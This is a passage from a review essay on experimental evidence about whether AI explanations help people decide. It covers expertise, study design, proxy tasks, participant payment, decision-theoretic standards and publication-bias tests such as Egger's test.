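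The 2023 X-ray experiment comes closest to answering that. It compared annotated with plain advice for 117 internal and emergency medicine physicians and 106 radiologists. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that annotations made the first group more accurate (P = 0.042) but had no significant effect on the radiologists (P = 0.12). This is weak evidence of a difference between the groups. If both effects were positive and equally precise, they would be nearly the same size, at about 2.0 and 1.6 standard errors from zero. The radiologists were also so accurate on most cases that they had little room to improve, and the analysis used only six cases per person.

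Other results are mixed. In one study that Jackson and colleagues describe, experts rated explanations lower in quality than non-experts did. In another, experts who found the explanations useful performed worse. In a third, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI was uncertain. In the brain-scan experiment, novices in particular found annotated advice more useful than plain advice. HospiMedica International's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that MIT researchers also found that the benefits and risks of explanations in diagnosing skin disease vary with the user's expertise.

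The evidence that expertise matters comes from a handful of studies that define experts differently and whose results differ on who gains more. It is too early to adopt a general rule such as "explanations are for beginners".

People in the same profession also respond differently to explanations. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), ten sonographers estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, first alone, then with predictions, then with explanations. Some did worse with the explanations than without them. Among the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved with explanations, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Such splits can arise by chance, because anyone's score varies from one set of cases to the next. Even if explanations helped every dermatologist by the same 2.8 points, the variation in the published scores would make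 more than a third appear to get worse or stay the same.

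## Reviews of how explanation studies are designed

An average of past experiments reflects the tasks, participants and explanations that researchers chose to study. Several reviews have catalogued those choices without pooling the results. They show that researchers mostly test explanations of single predictions, often online, on tasks that already had public data. Only a fifth to a third of the papers measure how well people perform with the AI, so meta-analyses of accuracy draw on only that subset. Some reviews also count how many studies found positive or null results, a method that can miss a real benefit.

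### How many papers test explanations on people

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus with a librarian's help and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. They kept those whose title or abstract had a word for a person, such as "human" or "user", just before a word for a test, such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". This left 253 papers, of which 16 were off topic. Three people scored each of the remaining 237 and found that 128 had tested their method with people, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254, and 109 had not.

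"Validation" here means that a paper reports some human test of its method, whatever the result. In many of the 128 papers, the test did little more than ask participants whether they found the method explainable, or it compared the method with an obviously worse one. Some papers had two or three experts as participants, and 13 did not report the number of participants. A paper could therefore count as validated without an AI-only group or any measure of people's decisions. It did not count if it only compared explanations with labels people supplied earlier, or if it described its method as explainable by design.

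The 0.7% is almost certainly too low. The search terms did not include "study" or "participant", so an abstract describing "a user study with 200 participants" would not have matched. Haag used a narrower criterion, counting only articles that tested explanations on people and measured their performance, and still found 235, nearly twice the 128 found by Suh and colleagues. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. But they also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, by Nauta and colleagues (2023), in which one in five papers included a test of the method with users, almost thirty times their own figure. Their 18,254 papers also include some that use explanations for scientific discovery, where a user study may be unnecessary.

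Of the 237 papers that mentioned something like user feedback or human evaluation, 109 had not tested their method on anyone. The exact share in the whole field is uncertain, but many explanation methods have never been tried on people, so a meta-analysis cannot include them.

### Tasks and models

Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, reviewed experiments on people who make decisions with AI, with or without explanations. They searched seven conferences from 2018 to 2021, followed citations, and left out studies in which people debugged or improved a model. Their abstract mentions over 100 papers and their methods section over 80. Counting the papers they cite for each type of task gives this distribution, in which a paper with several tasks can appear more than once:

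| Area | Papers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Finance and business | 15 | Incomes, loans, property prices |
| Leisure | 13 | Music recommendations, speed dating, chess |
| Law and public services | 12 | Reoffending, bail, child maltreatment |
| Artificial tasks | 9 | Medicines for aliens, counting jellybeans |
| Medicine | 8 | Cancer images, stroke rehabilitation |
| Education | 7 | Grades, admissions |
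| Professional | 6 | Promotions, sorting emails |
| Generic | 6 | Recognising objects, judging reviews |
| Other | 12 | Fake reviews, nutrition, forest cover |

Eleven of the 12 papers on law and public services concern reoffending or bail, more than all the medical papers combined. Lai and colleagues think this is because popular datasets about defendants are available. They found relatively little research on hiring, despite public concern about AI in that area, and attribute this to a lack of data. The income task uses another popular dataset, whose threshold of $50,000 a year they call outdated and somewhat arbitrary. Many of the tasks would require expertise in real life, but the participants were seldom experts.

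By the same kind of count, 36 papers used simple models such as logistic regression or decision trees, 20 used deep learning, and in 11 the researchers made up the AI's output. Inventing the output lets researchers set the AI's accuracy and choose its mistakes. But explanations that help people spot invented mistakes may not help them spot the different mistakes a real model might make.

Lai and colleagues also distinguish two sources of correct answers. In an *emulation* task, such as recognising a horse in a photograph, the correct answer comes from human judgement, and people are usually good at the task. In a *discovery* task, such as predicting reoffending, the correct answer comes from events that people do not control, and a model may have found patterns that nobody knew about. Most experiments use discovery tasks, where people have more to gain from AI but find it hard to tell whether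 a surprising pattern is real or a coincidence in the data. If explanations help mainly when people can check them, as the maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggests, researchers have mostly tested them where checking is difficult.

### Explanations and measures

Two later reviews focus on explanations. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) analysed 97 papers published over five years at nine conferences on AI and human-computer interaction. They included any paper that used an explainable model or technique and assessed it with people. In *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, Reinhard, Li, Peters and Leimeister (2026) included only experiments. They searched 20 journals and conferences on information systems and human-computer interaction for papers from 2000 to May 2025, followed citations, and included 107 papers.

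Reinhard and colleagues sorted what researchers varied and measured into four linked stages from psychology: stimulus, organism, response and consequences. An explanation (the stimulus) may change how a user sees the system (the organism), for example by raising trust. That may change whether the user follows the advice (the response), and so how accurate the decisions are (the consequences). The stages are a useful way to organise experiments, but the review did not test whether each one causes the next.

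Explanations of why a model made a prediction were the most common type in both reviews. Reinhard and colleagues found them in 74 of the 107 papers, in forms such as feature weights, highlighted words and traces of the system's reasoning. Examples and similar cases appeared in 23 papers, and counterfactuals in 14. Only six papers examined combinations of explanations. Among the papers Rong and colleagues analysed, about 35 used feature-based explanations, mostly of single predictions, while seven used examples and four used counterfactuals.

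The two sets differ more in what researchers measured:

| Outcome | Rong and colleagues (97 papers) | Reinhard and colleagues (107 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 31 (32%) | 51 (48%) |
| Understanding of the AI | 38 (39%) | 19 (18%) |
| Following the AI's advice | Included in trust | 37 (35%) |
| Recognising the AI's mistakes | No separate count | 7 (7%) |
| Performance | 20 (21%) | 35 (33%) |

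Part of the difference comes from definitions. Rong and colleagues count agreement with the AI as "observed trust", while Reinhard and colleagues treat it as a response. Rong and colleagues also put finding a model's faults or biases under usability, so their performance category covers mainly decisions made with an AI's help. In both reviews, trust is a more common outcome than performance, and very few papers in the larger set measured whether people noticed wrong advice.

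Papers that measure trust often measure different things. In the set from Rong and colleagues, nine papers used their own questionnaires, and five of those had participants rate a single statement, such as "I trust the system's recommendation". *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, a survey of experimental methods, found that researchers often do not build a definition of trust into their experiments, which makes the results hard to compare. Atf and Lewis's average correlation between explainability and trust may therefore combine measurements of several different attitudes.

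Rong and colleagues also point out that most researchers did not first check whether their explanations accurately reflected how the model worked. If an explanation is wrong about the model, a null result does not show that an accurate one would have been useless. A rise in trust may be only a placebo effect, since people can find a false explanation reassuring.

### From 97 papers to an average

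Just over 55% of the user studies that Rong and colleagues examined assigned each participant to one condition. In about 30%, every participant went through all the conditions, and the rest mixed the two designs. Researchers often test everyone in all conditions when participants are hard to find. One such study had 14 medical professionals and another had five radiologists. This supports the suspicion that Haag's meta-analysis left out studies of experts when it excluded these designs.

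Of the 20 papers that measured performance, 12 are on the review's list of studies with separate groups. So only about one in eight of the 97 papers clearly meets these two requirements for Haag's meta-analysis, which also requires an AI-only group and a standard deviation.

The narrow selection affects what an average means. Researchers chose settings where they had a dataset, a model they could build and participants they could afford, rather than sampling from the places where people use AI. A random-effects model treats the studies as a sample from a wider population of settings, so here its average and prediction interval describe settings that are convenient to study.

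A simple example shows how much the mix can matter. Suppose that explanations have an effect of 0.05 when lay people judge defendants or incomes, and 0.50 when professionals inspect images. If professionals account for a tenth of the weight in a meta-analysis, the average is

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.095

If they account for half, the average is 0.275. The explanations are no better in the second case, and neither average is close to the true effect in either setting. Another hundred experiments with crowdworkers would narrow the confidence interval but make the average even less useful to a hospital.

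Moderator analysis can separate the two settings if there are enough studies of each. It cannot estimate effects for combinations that almost no studies have tested, such as counterfactual explanations for experts, or separate the effects of features that nearly always occur together. The 2022 meta-analysis had this second problem when comparing text and tables.

### Counting positive and null results

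Many reviews summarise results by counting how many papers found a benefit, a method known as vote counting. The counts of clinician studies in the previous section are an example. Rong and colleagues sorted papers that compared explanations with no explanations into two columns. A paper can appear in both if its results differed between explanations or measures:

| Outcome | Positive effect | No significant benefit, mixed or negative |
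|---|---|---|
| Trust | 9 | 9 |
| Felt understanding | 8 | 3 |
| Tested understanding | 8 | 7 |
| Performance | 9 | 3 |

The second column groups harmful explanations with ones that seemed to help but missed statistical significance. This grouping matters a great deal when experiments are small.

If 20 experiments each compared 100 people with explanations to 100 without, each estimate of the benefit (Hedges' g) would have a standard error of about 0.14 and would have to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant. If the true benefit were 0.20 in all 20 experiments, each would have only a 29% chance of a significant result. A reviewer would therefore expect about six positive results and 14 null ones, and might wrongly conclude that explanations usually do nothing or that they work only in certain settings.

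Pooling the same experiments gives an average close to 0.20, with a confidence interval of about 0.14 to 0.26, which excludes zero. More experiments would narrow this interval but would not correct the vote count. With 200 experiments, the reviewer would expect about 59 positive results and 141 null ones, and the wrong conclusion would look better supported.

If the estimates cannot be pooled, counting how many are positive works better than counting how many are statistically significant. In the example, about 18 of the 20 estimates would be positive, which would be very unlikely if explanations had no effect. This count does not show whether the benefit is large enough to matter.

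Vote counts can also be too favourable. The performance row above has nine papers with a positive effect and three without, which looks much more encouraging than Haag's average gain of about one percentage point. But the vote-counting review also describes two experiments that are missing from the row. In one, explanations had no significant effect on performance, and in the other, they helped novices but made experts worse. The review also describes its comparison groups as having "no explanations", which could mean that participants saw only the AI's prediction or that they had no AI help at all, so part of the benefit may come from the prediction.

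The result can also depend on the reviewer. In an experiment by Panigutti and colleagues (2022), explanations of medical suggestions made people follow the advice more but did not significantly increase the trust they reported. Rong and colleagues put this result in the second column of their table, but list it in their text among the papers that found a positive effect on trust.

### Different definitions of an explanation

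Reviews disagree about whether confidence scores count as explanations. Reinhard and colleagues treat them as a type of explanation, and 17 of the papers they reviewed included scores or similar information about the system's performance. Rong and colleagues likewise list a gain in trust from confidence scores as an effect of explanations. Haag, by contrast, counts such scores as part of AI-only support.

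Both reviews include systems that recommend films, music or products, where no answer is objectively right. Researchers in that area often count it as a success when people accept more suggestions. In a medical or legal experiment, higher acceptance could mean that people accepted more wrong advice. A review that counts higher acceptance as a positive result in both areas therefore combines improvements with possible harm.

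The totals in these reviews also depend on where the reviewers looked, so none is an estimate of how many experiments exist. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025) covers 65 user studies, and *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) covers 100 publications on interactive systems. In *Theorizing Explanations*, Herz and Klesel (2026) found 44 studies in information systems research alone.

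### What newer experiments change

The earliest experiment reviewed by Reinhard and colleagues dates from 2001 and tested explanations in a knowledge-based system, which reasons from stored expert knowledge. Experiments became much more common from 2018, but most tested decision aids and recommendation systems. Only a few papers used a working AI, and Reinhard and colleagues found little research on generative models or on agents that carry out tasks for users.

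Recent experiments with language models make the added effect of explanation harder to isolate. A language model often gives its answer and its reasons in the same text, so researchers have to remove the reasons to create an AI-only condition, as Marusich and colleagues did with GPT-4o. If participants can ask follow-up questions, two people in the same group may see quite different explanations. The experiment then measures the effect of being able to ask for reasons rather than that of any particular reason.

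In the experiments behind the accuracy averages, a person typically accepts or rejects one prediction at a time. Someone who delegates a long task to an agent has to decide instead what to hand over, when to intervene and which of many steps to check. The pooled results for explanations that show feature weights or similar cases are a poor guide to whether an agent's account of its work helps with these decisions.

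## Proxy tasks, stakes and payment

Some experiments on explanations use proxy tasks, such as predicting the AI's answer, instead of real decisions, and many pay participants the same amount however good their answers are. Both choices can affect how useful an explanation looks. Predicting the AI's answer forces participants to study explanations they might otherwise ignore, and flat pay gives them no financial reason to check the explanations. Past results are hard to correct for these effects because the few experiments that randomly varied pay or stakes had mixed results on whether higher stakes make people more careful.

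### Predicting the AI's answer or judging the meal

Buçinca and colleagues ran two online experiments with the same 24 photographs of meals. For each meal, the question was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered 18 of the 24 questions correctly.

The AI's explanations showed either four photographs of meals it classed as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. Participants who got explanations saw each form for half of the meals.

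In the proxy experiment, 183 people saw a meal's true fat content and an explanation, then predicted the AI's answer. In the other experiment, 102 people judged the meals themselves: 18 unaided, 19 with only the AI's answer, and 65 with both the answer and explanations. The proxy experiment paid participants a flat $2, and the other paid a flat $5.

| | Predicting the AI: examples | Predicting the AI: ingredients | Judging meals: examples | Judging meals: ingredients |
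|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred this form | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct, all meals | 64% | 64% | about 74% | about 73% |
| Correct, where the AI went wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

The proxy experiment suggested that users would prefer examples, but people who judged the meals themselves preferred the ingredient lists. These people overruled the AI's wrong answers much more often with examples (p = 0.01), a difference the proxy experiment did not reveal. Their stated preferences were no better a guide, since they trusted and preferred the ingredient lists.

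Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is mental effort. In the proxy experiment, people could not answer without studying the explanation, and they found the ingredient lists more demanding than the examples. People judging meals could skip that work and accept the AI's answer, and a detailed list may have made the AI look competent. When 11 other people judged meals while thinking aloud, eight preferred the examples, which was also the preference in the proxy experiment. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay more attention, but 11 people, mostly graduate students, could easily differ from crowdworkers for other reasons.

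The result is narrower than the paper's title, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, might suggest. Overall accuracy barely differed between the two forms, because people did slightly better with the ingredient lists when the AI was right. Each person saw only three wrong AI answers with each form. With only two forms to compare, preference and performance can only agree or disagree, so the experiment cannot show how often preferences mislead. However, the team repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

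The 2022 meta-analysis took a six-point added effect of explanation from this experiment, but the evidence for that effect is also weaker than the published p-value (0.02) suggests. The test seems to treat 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent, though answers from the same person tend to be alike, and only 19 people were in the AI-only group.

### Later work on fraud detection

Studies that use real decisions instead of proxy tasks can still reach different conclusions when their set-ups differ. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) describes an experiment in which fraud analysts accepted or declined real online payments, using a working model's risk score and an explanation of it. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) reports a follow-up that matched the analysts' working conditions more closely. Its conclusions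 were "drastically different" from the earlier study's, and it found no evidence that any of three popular explanation methods added any benefit.

Such experiments are expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to screen explanations first. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) tested simulated users, which are algorithms that stand in for participants. The simulated results generally agreed with those of the follow-up experiment, as neither showed a significant difference between the three methods. This is only mild support for simulation, because the follow-up had limited statistical power and two tests can easily both produce null results.

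### When a proxy task is the right test

Predicting a model's output is close to the real task for people whose goal is to understand the model. A developer may want to know which inputs will make a model fail, and an auditor may want to know how a lender's model would treat a different applicant.

Proxy tasks can also help diagnose whether an explanation fails because people cannot understand it or because they understand it but do not bother to use it. If participants cannot predict the AI's answers even when they have to study its explanations, paying them to be more careful will probably not help much. *Explain to Decide* (Rogha, 2023) describes a classification by Doshi-Velez and Kim that separates tests in the intended application from "human-grounded" tests, which usually give lay people a simplified task. Starting with the simplified task is reasonable as long as nobody treats its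 result as a forecast of performance in the application.

A proxy task still needs a sensible baseline. In the experiment with meals, participants knew the true fat content, so they could have scored 75% by always predicting that the AI would be right. They averaged 64%, and did not match this simple rule with either form of explanation. A better measure of understanding is how often people foresee the AI's mistakes, and participants foresaw about 40% of them.

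### What it is worth to check an explanation

Payment matters because checking takes time. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who either accepts the AI's advice or works out the answer alone. A correct answer earns a reward γ, a wrong one costs a penalty β, and working it out takes effort worth λ. Someone who cares only about the payoff will accept the advice whenever

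P(AI is right) ≥ P(person is right) − λ / (γ + β)

Because effort is costly, this person will sometimes accept advice even when working alone would be more accurate. The same reasoning applies to explanations. Checking one is worthwhile if

increase in the chance of being right × (γ + β) > cost of checking

Suppose each correct answer earns 10 cents, and checking the explanation raises a participant's chance of being right from 70% to 90%. Checking then earns an extra 0.20 × 10 = 2 cents on average. If checking takes 20 seconds, that is $3.60 an hour. A participant who could earn $12 an hour on another task gives up 6.7 cents in those 20 seconds, so they lose money by checking.

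| Payment for each answer | Expected gain from checking | Is it worth 20 seconds at $12 an hour? |
|---|---|---|
| Flat pay | 0 cents | No |
| 10 cents if right | 2 cents | No |
| 10 cents if right, minus 10 cents if wrong | 4 cents | No |
| 50 cents if right | 10 cents | Yes |

A designer could get the same result by making the explanation quicker to check. At $12 an hour, a gain of 2 cents makes up for six seconds spent checking.

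A penalty or a larger bonus increases the difference in pay between a right and a wrong answer. Penalties may have more effect than the table implies, since people tend to dislike losing money more than they like gaining it. Other schemes can weaken the incentive without the researcher noticing. If a researcher pays a $5 bonus to everyone with more than 65% accuracy, and the AI is right 75% of the time, participants can usually earn the bonus by accepting all its answers. If a researcher draws one of 20 answers at random and pays $1 for a correct one, each correct answer adds only 5 cents to a participant's pay on average.

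People also make an effort for reasons other than money. With flat pay and examples, the participants who judged meals still gave the right answer in 63% of the cases where the AI was wrong. The calculation is a guide to how a change in payment might shift behaviour, and should not be read as a prediction that nobody on flat pay will check anything.

### How researchers pay participants

Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed payment in 97 papers on crowdworkers who made decisions with AI. The papers date from before December 2023, and not all of them tested explanations.

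| What the paper reports | Papers out of 97 |
|---|---|
| A base payment | 83 |
| A bonus | 52 |
| Both | 47 |
| Discussion of how incentives may have affected the results | 12 |
| How the researchers told participants about the incentives | 5 |
| Nothing about payment | 8 |

These totals imply that 36 papers reported a base payment and no bonus. The review gives this figure as 41, which does not fit its other counts. Participants were paid for performance in fewer than 54% of the papers, because some bonuses rewarded people for completing an optional survey or depended partly on luck.

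The review gives no average bonus, but the schemes it quotes vary widely. One paid $2.50 plus 5 cents per correct answer, another paid £0.50 per correct answer, and a third paid 5 cents per correct answer and deducted 2 cents per wrong one. Researchers seldom explained how they chose the amount. By the calculation above, 5 cents an answer would rarely justify 20 seconds of checking, so even an experiment with a bonus may give people little reason to look at the explanation.

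Researchers often say they added a bonus to make a task more realistic. For example, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy acknowledge in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) that nobody would hold their participants responsible for a wrong guess about someone's income, but say that a bonus based on outcomes mitigated this. A bonus can give people a reason to be accurate, but a few cents may not reproduce the pressure on a loan officer whose mistakes affect applicants and the bank.

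Kaur and colleagues consider offering larger bonuses for correct answers when the AI is wrong, which would discourage people from accepting everything the AI suggests. They advise against this when researchers want to know how people naturally rely on an AI, because it would reward the behaviour the researchers are trying to measure.

### Experiments that randomise payment or stakes

The most relevant experiment varied both the bonus and the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave 114 people difficult mazes and an AI's suggested exit. Half also saw the AI's route highlighted. Everyone earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other, in random order.

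Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was 50 cents rather than 1 cent, a reduction of 0.93 on the statistical model's scale (95% credible interval 0.41 to 1.46). Highlighting the route reduced this over-reliance by 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36), so an explanation that was easy to check made more difference than the higher bonus. Because the study tested the two effects on over-reliance separately, these results do not show whether the higher bonus made the explanation more useful. The effect of the bonus may also be larger than it would be if each participant had seen only one amount, because 1 cent seems especially small next to 50 cents.

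Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, found the opposite effect on over-reliance. Participants looked for signs of an invented bone disease in pictures of block-shaped creatures, first alone and then with an AI that was right 70% of the time. The analysis covered 52 people, randomly assigned to low or raised stakes:

| | Low stakes | Raised stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Promised bonus | £1.50 | £4.50 |
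| Accuracy needed for the full bonus | 75% | 90% |
| Accuracy at which the bonus fell to zero | 60% | 75% |
| Description of the disease | Mild | Life-threatening |

When the stakes were higher, people took longer over each AI-assisted decision but were no more accurate, and they accepted more wrong advice. Johnson suggests that pressure may lead people who are unsure of their own judgement to defer to the AI, perhaps to share the responsibility.

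This is surprising, because anyone who always followed the AI would have been right 70% of the time and so earned no bonus under raised stakes. The result is also fragile. The groups were small, and the bonus, required accuracy and disease description all changed together, so any of them could be responsible. Participants in both groups gave the task a median importance of 5 out of 5, so there is no sign that the raised stakes felt higher. Johnson did not test explanations.

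Holstein and colleagues kept the maximum bonus at £1.80 and changed what people had to do to earn it. They randomly assigned 180 people to three payment schemes for identifying distorted images. For each image, participants saw the AI's answer and either accepted it or chose to solve the image themselves:

| Payment for a correct answer | Accepted without solving | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6p either way | 50.5% | 64.3% |
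| 3p, plus 3p for solving it oneself | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| 3p, plus 6p for solving it oneself when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% |

The bonuses clearly changed how often people accepted the AI's answer outright. Some of this change was superficial, because people who chose to solve an image themselves sometimes gave the AI's answer anyway. They did so 45% of the time with the 3p bonus and 17% of the time without a bonus. Some would have reached that answer independently, but others said they had agreed with the AI and wanted the extra money.

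The evidence on accuracy is much weaker than the paper states. The paper calls the one-point gain from the targeted bonus highly significant, with a t-value of 5.04. But a difference of 0.09 standard deviations between two groups of 60 people should give a t-value of only about 0.5, so the gain could easily be due to chance. The reported test apparently used something other than people as the unit of analysis.

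Higher stakes do not seem to affect trust much either. Johnson found no significant difference in trust between the two groups, and Kaur and colleagues cite another experiment in which the amount at stake had no effect on lay people's trust in a model. These experiments suggest that payment can change how people use an AI, but they do not show that higher stakes generally lead to better decisions. None of them shows how much higher stakes would change the added effect of explanation.

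### When is a wrong answer evidence of bias?

Researchers often conclude from such experiments that people over-rely on AI or use explanations badly. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that most experiments cannot support this conclusion. Their argument has four premises:

1. A good decision is the one with the best expected result given the available information, even if it turns out badly. It is not a mistake to take an umbrella when rain is likely just because the day stays dry.
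2. To identify that decision, people must know their options, the possible outcomes, how the researcher will score each combination, and enough about how the displayed information relates to the outcome to judge the probabilities.
3. When people lack some of this information, they have to guess, and different people may end up solving different problems.
4. Researchers can therefore call people's decisions biased only if a perfectly rational person could have worked out the best decision from the same information.

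One of their examples is an imaginary experiment on booking flights, in which an AI predicts delays and participants lose the same amount for booking a delayed flight as for rejecting a punctual one. In a simplified version with invented numbers, participants learn that the AI is right 80% of the time, for delayed and punctual flights alike, but not how often flights are delayed. If half of all flights are delayed, a delay warning is right 80% of the time, and participants should reject the flight. If only 10% are delayed, the AI correctly warns about 8 of every 100 flights and wrongly warns about 18, so a warning is right only 31% of the time, and participants should book. Participants who do not know the delay rate cannot tell which situation applies, so it would be unfair to call either choice biased.

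Hullman and colleagues then examined 46 studies from the review by Lai and colleagues and found that their own framework applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information to identify the best decision in at least one condition, and four did not report enough to tell. Fourteen paid a flat rate. Only seven scored answers in the analysis by the same rule that set participants' pay.

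Participants may draw on their own knowledge. For example, anyone who has flown knows roughly how often flights are late. Hullman and colleagues argue that the experiment then also tests whether participants' beliefs happen to match the researcher's data. They recommend accounting for this knowledge, for example by asking participants for a first answer and treating the decision as a choice between that answer and the AI's. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) takes this approach. Its baseline is the payoff from always keeping one's own answer or always following the AI, whichever is higher.

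Leaving the scoring unclear in an experiment just adds differences between participants that nobody can interpret. Some researchers might consider unclear goals more realistic, since real decisions are vague too, but people outside the laboratory have goals of their own, such as arriving in time for a wedding, that do not carry over to an imaginary flight. Hullman and colleagues accept vague tasks in research that describes how people behave without judging how well they decide.

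The argument does not depend on people being rational or on small payments motivating them, both of which others doubt. It uses a rational person only as a standard of comparison, much as a marking scheme does not assume that every student will get full marks. On payment, Hullman and colleagues note that bonuses will have little effect if using the information barely increases the expected reward. In response to the worry that giving everyone one clear goal suppresses real differences in values, they argue that differences caused by unclear instructions are weak evidence of what people value.

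The argument does not undermine the averages in the accuracy meta-analyses. Hullman and colleagues agree that a randomised experiment can show that one group made more correct decisions than another, even if participants knew little about the task. The meta-analyses measure the added effect of explanation with this kind of comparison. But according to the argument, such an experiment cannot show that the people who did worse used the information irrationally.

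Knowing how often the AI is right matters less for some tasks than for others. In a maze task, participants do not need this information because they can trace the suggested route and see for certain whether it reaches the exit. When they predict reoffending or income, they cannot check the AI's answer this way, because a case description never settles it.

Even in the maze, over-reliance can't be called a bias without taking effort into account. Tracing a long route may not be worth a 1-cent bonus. If the researcher's scoring rule counts only correct answers, a participant who accepts the AI's suggestion without checking will seem to have decided badly. Under the model by Holstein and colleagues, which also accounts for effort, the same participant may have made the best available choice.

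## Publication bias, statistical power and replication

A meta-analysis can only average published results, so its average will be too high if researchers are more likely to publish experiments in which explanations helped. Haag tested for this bias and found no sign of it, but the test was so imprecise that it could easily have missed a bias as large as the average effect of 0.09. The experiments are also small. One of typical size has about an 8% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09, and any statistically significant benefit it finds will greatly exaggerate an effect that small.

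### Funnel plots and Egger's test

A funnel plot shows each result as a point, with the effect on the horizontal axis and the standard error on the vertical axis. The most precise results are at the top. Results from large experiments should fall close to the average, while those from small ones should scatter widely on both sides, forming an upside-down funnel. If small experiments that found no benefit stay unpublished, the lower left corner will be emptier than the lower right.

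Egger's test puts a number on this lopsidedness. Here are three invented experiments:

| People per group | Standard error (SE) | g | 1/SE | g/SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 5 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.625 |

The test fits a straight line to the last two columns:

g/SE = intercept + slope × (1/SE)

In this example the intercept is 0.5 and the slope is 0.05. Multiplying both sides by SE shows what the two numbers mean:

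g = 0.05 + 0.5 × SE

The slope estimates the effect in an infinitely large experiment. The intercept measures how fast effects grow as experiments get less precise, and it should be near zero if effects don't depend on experiment size. The fixed-effect average of these three results is 0.12, more than twice the slope of 0.05.

Brini and Leung stress that the test detects small-study effects, whatever their cause. Small studies may have weaker methods, or their participants may benefit more. The factory experiment by Senoner and colleagues had only 48 workers and a very large effect, perhaps because heatmaps suited the job well. A funnel plot cannot distinguish a real effect of this kind from publication bias.

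### What the tests found

| Meta-analysis and comparison | Egger's estimate | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haag: explained AI against unaided | 0.72 | −2.44 to 3.87 | 0.66 |
| Haag: explained AI against AI-only | 0.27 | −0.54 to 1.07 | 0.52 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024: synergy | −0.67 | −2.39 to 1.04 | 0.44 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024: augmentation | 1.96 | 0.76 to 3.16 | 0.002 |
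| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026: synergy | not given | not given | 0.098 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026: augmentation | not given | not given | below 0.001 |

Haag's conclusion from the first two rows, that selective publication is unlikely to have biased the results, is too strong. The average comparison with an AI-only group had about 113 people across both groups, which gives a standard error of about 0.19. An intercept of 0.27 would then inflate the effect by 0.27 × 0.19 = 0.05, which is more than half of the average effect. An intercept of 0.47 would account for all of it, and the interval extends up to 1.07. The interval also extends down to −0.54, which would mean that the average is too low.

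This test could reliably have detected only a large bias. The intercept has a standard error of about 0.41, so the true intercept would have to be about 1.2 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. An intercept of that size would inflate a typical result by 0.22, more than twice the average effect.

Much of this imprecision comes from real differences between the experiments. The true effects seem to have a standard deviation of about 0.22, so variation in tasks and explanations scatters the points in the funnel plot at least as much as chance does. This scatter makes it hard to see whether studies are missing from one corner of the plot. The test also treats the 68 comparisons as independent, so the real uncertainty is probably even greater.

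For augmentation, both meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues found clear asymmetry. An estimate of 1.96 means that results with a standard error of 0.3 were on average 0.39 higher than results with a standard error of 0.1. Part of this asymmetry may be arithmetic, because the standard error of g depends slightly on g itself. With 50 people per group, the standard error is 0.20 for an effect of zero and about 0.24 for an effect of 2, so very large effects look less precise even when the experiments are the same size.

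For the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues also used trim-and-fill, a method that estimates how many results are missing from one side of the funnel plot and adds mirror images of results from the other side. It added none for either outcome. They acknowledge that this is not conclusive, since Egger's test suggested asymmetry for augmentation. Augmentation measures the benefit of AI help in general, so bias in those results would not necessarily affect the estimated effect of adding explanations.

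Atf and Lewis describe the funnel plot for explainability and trust as symmetrical and infer that there is little publication bias. But a symmetrical plot does not rule out errors that all the studies share. If people's answering habits added 0.1 to every correlation, the whole funnel would move to the right and keep its shape.

### Biases that leave the funnel symmetrical

Researchers can also selectively report results from a single experiment. Suppose a team measures performance in three unrelated ways, explanations affect none of them, and the team publishes only the best result. That result will on average be about 0.85 standard errors above zero, or 0.16 in an experiment of typical size. If all experiments were about that size and all teams did this, the funnel plot would be symmetrical around an average of 0.16 even though the true effect was zero. Real measures are correlated, so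 the inflation would usually be smaller. Experiments of different sizes would produce some asymmetry, but the result of Egger's test could not show that this practice was the cause.

The test also cannot use results that authors leave out. Haag excluded 101 articles on explanations because they reported no quantitative measure of task performance. Most of these teams probably never measured it, but some may have done so, found no effect and reported on trust instead. The only way to find out would be to compare the articles with the researchers' preregistered plans.

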